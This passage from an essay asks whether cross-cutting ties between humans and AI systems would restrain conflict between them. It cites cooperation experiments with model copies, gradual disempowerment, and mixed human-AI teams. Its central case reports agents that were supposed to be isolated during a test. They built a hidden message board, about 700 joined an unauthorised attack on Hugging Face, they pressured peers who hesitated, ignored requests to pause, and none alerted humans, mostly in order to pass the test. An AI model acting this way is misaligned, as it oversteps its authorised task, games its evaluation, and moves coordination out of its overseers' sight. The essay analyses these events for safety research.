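Cross-cutting ties could help with the first problem. Humans and AI systems who worked in the same firms would know more about each other's abilities, and could correct a false belief about who would win a conflict. These ties would help less with the second problem, unless AI systems that broke a promise to humans would also lose allies they still needed. If AI systems expected to need human support less each year, the prospect of future alliances would restrain them less and less.

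Goldstein's third problem is how severe a war would become, which was also Coser's main concern. Armies have sometimes limited wars without a formal agreement, by stopping at a river or sparing civilians. Such limits work best when both sides have something similar to lose. AI systems may have no civilians or territory, and their data centres may be in human cities.

Goldstein proposes remedies that would have opposite effects on cross-cutting ties. Giving AI systems their own territory, such as Antarctica, would create a border at which a war could stop. But it would also separate humans from AI systems by region and government, so several lines of division would coincide. Giving AI systems political rights and a national identity within existing states would make those lines cross. Goldstein intends this to make AI systems identify with a human state instead of an AI government. If Coser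 was right, the second remedy would better keep a conflict from becoming severe, though the border might help more once a war had begun.

### Recruiting copies

A rebel leader usually faces a divided audience and people who leave the fighting to others. Both obstacles depend on recruits having separate minds and interests. If the recruits are copies of one model, the same appeal may persuade nearly all of them or nearly none.

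Copies of a model may not always cooperate. In *The AI in the Mirror* (Long and Teplica, 2025), pairs of models played a 20-round game. Every round, each player received 10 points and chose how many to put into a pool, which the researchers multiplied by 1.6 and divided equally. A player got back only 0.8 points for each point it contributed, so each did better by keeping its points, but both did better if both contributed than if neither did. The researchers told some models only that they were playing another AI agent, and falsely told others that their opponent was the same model as themselves.

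Telling these 2025 models that they were playing themselves did not consistently make them contribute more. The effect depended on their other instructions. When the researchers told both players to put the common good first, GPT-4o contributed about 2.3 points less per round if it was also told it was playing itself. When they told both players to be selfish, it contributed about 3 points more. (One sentence in the paper describes a decrease for selfish pairs, but the table shows an increase.) In a second study with reworded instructions and fewer reminders, most of the differences were below one point, and several changed direction.

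Copies can also act alike when they would do better to differ. *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (2026) had groups of agents choose between two services for their jobs. After seeing a shared record, agents from four of the five models sent nearly all their requests to the same service, and work was lost as a result. All five models completed fewer jobs than would be expected if each agent had chosen independently at random, with the best odds. When each agent had a private random number that it could have used to vary its choice, agents from two of the models still chose almost unanimously.

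Similar minds therefore find it easier to do the same thing, but harder to divide up a job without discussion. People often manage that division by choosing an option that stands out, an idea that *Tacit Coordination of Large Language Models* (2026) traces to the economist Thomas Schelling. Communication removes much of the difficulty, as an incident at OpenAI in July 2026 showed.

### A message board at OpenAI

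OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of tens of thousands of agents, which were supposed to work in isolation. Some of the tasks were impossible, and agents stuck on them found a way to leave one another messages. Over the following days, many of them took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt examined the records on behalf of two AI safety organisations, METR and Redwood Research, in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026).

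About 1,200 agents used the message board, and about 700 joined the attack. During the main part of the attack, 533 agents were active on the board, and more than 90% of them participated. Around 95% of those involved were copies of one internal model, and the rest were copies of another OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol.

The usual obstacles to recruitment were almost absent. Agents shared discoveries that did not help with their own tasks, and Wijk and colleagues saw little sign of agents leaving the work to others. Some ran experiments that would probably make them fail their own task, because the results might help other agents. Other agents recruited them for these experiments, usually choosing those with little time left and sometimes pressing those who hesitated.

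Solidarity was a secondary motive, however. Wijk and colleagues had AI agents classify the reasoning of 100 participants who joined in the busiest hour. Of these, 97 were interested in how the test was scored, and 21 mentioned helping their peers or the group. Most of them expected the attack to help them pass the test, so their interests already coincided.

Many agents recognised that the attack was outside their task, but the investigators found only one that refused altogether. A handful considered alerting humans, but none did. If each of the 1,200 agents had independently had even a 1% chance of alerting a human, the chance that none would do so would have been about 6 in a million. Either each agent's chance was far lower than 1% or their decisions were closely linked. Both possibilities make it less likely that a member of a large conspiracy among AI systems would expose it. But these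 agents had no obvious way to reach a human and were operating with reduced safeguards.

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes agents adopting goals from one another. One agent hesitated because it had no authority to attack Hugging Face, until another told it to go ahead and gave it a six-minute deadline. OpenAI believes the unauthorised communication came from training in which agents learned to work in teams. If so, different training might reduce it.

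The agents were not always united. Some ignored requests to pause and got in each other's way. After one accidentally impersonated another, several began signing their messages. Contact between them could also make them more restrained. When one agent proposed emailing a researcher to ask for access to a dataset, another vetoed the idea as manipulative, and the first dropped it.

The incident does not count against Coser's thesis, because the agents had no cross-cutting ties. They had the same developer and nearly the same training, were taking the same test, and had no human colleagues. The incident is better evidence of how quickly recruitment can succeed when agents' affiliations all coincide. Agents from rival developers, working for different firms and answering to users, might have been much harder to recruit. Goldstein recommends varied designs because systems that think differently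 should find it harder to act together. The incident cannot test that idea, because both models came from OpenAI.

### Teams that need both kinds of member

The mixed associations Varshney studied gave both Hindus and Muslims something to lose from conflict. A firm that employs humans and AI systems would restrain conflict between them in the same way only if they needed each other.

At present they often do. In August 2025, Anthropic surveyed 132 of its engineers and researchers, who reported using Claude in about 60% of their work. But more than half said they could fully hand over at most a fifth of their work. Models have improved much since then, so the share that still needs a person is probably smaller now.

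The investigation at OpenAI is a more recent example, in which humans and AI agents each supplied something the other lacked. Three people had six days to study more than 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of words long. They relied on AI agents, which wrote well over a thousand pages of analysis. Wijk and colleagues say they could not have done the work in that time without the agents. But the agents also made mistakes that the investigators believe a careful human would have avoided, and often sided with the agents they were studying.

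Research on mixed teams suggests that this balance may not last. Michelle Vaccaro and colleagues combined 106 experiments in 2024 and found that, on average, humans and AI together did worse than the better of the two alone. The combination tended to do better than the human alone when the human was the stronger of the two, but worse than the AI alone when the AI was stronger. As AI systems improve, firms will have less reason to keep people on teams to improve the work. However, the average includes many tasks in which the human only received advice from a system, which is a weak form of teamwork.

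AI systems may also replace ties between humans. In 2025, Fabrizio Dell'Acqua and colleagues reported an experiment with 776 professionals at Procter & Gamble. One person with AI did about as well as a pair without it. Technical and commercial staff usually proposed ideas that reflected their own side of the business, but those with AI produced more balanced ones, so an engineer with AI has less need of a colleague in sales. Some of Anthropic's staff also said they now asked Claude questions they would once have asked each other. If the Catholic weaver can learn everything she needs from an AI system, she has less reason to go to the guild and meet Protestants there.

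A mixed team also needs members who believe one another. *Truth or Tribe* (2026) raises the concern that agents with an assigned identity may discount useful information from outside their group. Such agents would be poor at correcting rumours, even if they worked in the same firm as the people who knew the truth. AI managers may also influence who joins the team. *Tradeoffs between objective outcomes and human enjoyment of work* (2026) studies how language models divide tasks between human and AI workers who differ in accuracy when the human's enjoyment also counts.

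Jha's work on Indian ports sets a stricter standard. Dependence restrained violence there because neither side could seize or copy what the other provided. Humans already own AI systems, so they can take what those systems produce without trading for it, and AI systems are learning to copy more of what humans do. AI systems still depend on people for electricity, chips and repairs, and the attack on Hugging Face faded after many of the agents stopped running at once. This one-way dependence gives humans control, but it would restrain an AI system only if the system had some aim that it could not pursue after being switched off.

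### When humans are no longer needed

*Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), by Jan Kulveit and colleagues, argues that economies, governments and cultures serve people partly because these institutions depend on people. Firms need workers and customers, and states need taxpayers and soldiers. If AI systems could fill these roles more cheaply, institutions would have less reason to respond to human wishes, and those that kept relying on people could lose out to competitors that didn't. The paper compares this with states that live on oil revenue and so depend less on their citizens' taxes.

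This could happen without any AI system rebelling, so the absence of open conflict would not show that humans were safe. Selway's index could also fail to detect the change, because two firms with 495 AI systems and 5 humans each would get the highest score whether or not either firm needed its humans.

The main objection is that people would still own the firms and elect the governments. They could tax the profits or require a human signature on important decisions, which would make people legally necessary even where they were no longer practically necessary. Kulveit and colleagues reply that when people lose influence in one area, they become weaker in the others. For example, wealth that no longer depends on human work can buy political influence, and a government that needs fewer people can more easily ignore them. Laws that protect a role for humans would work only while humans had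 the power to enforce them.

Jha's ports stayed calmer long after the old trade had gone, which offers some hope that groups can remain restrained after they stop needing each other. But people in the ports passed the customs on, whereas a firm that replaces its AI systems every few months would have to rely on the developer to train the same habits into each new model.
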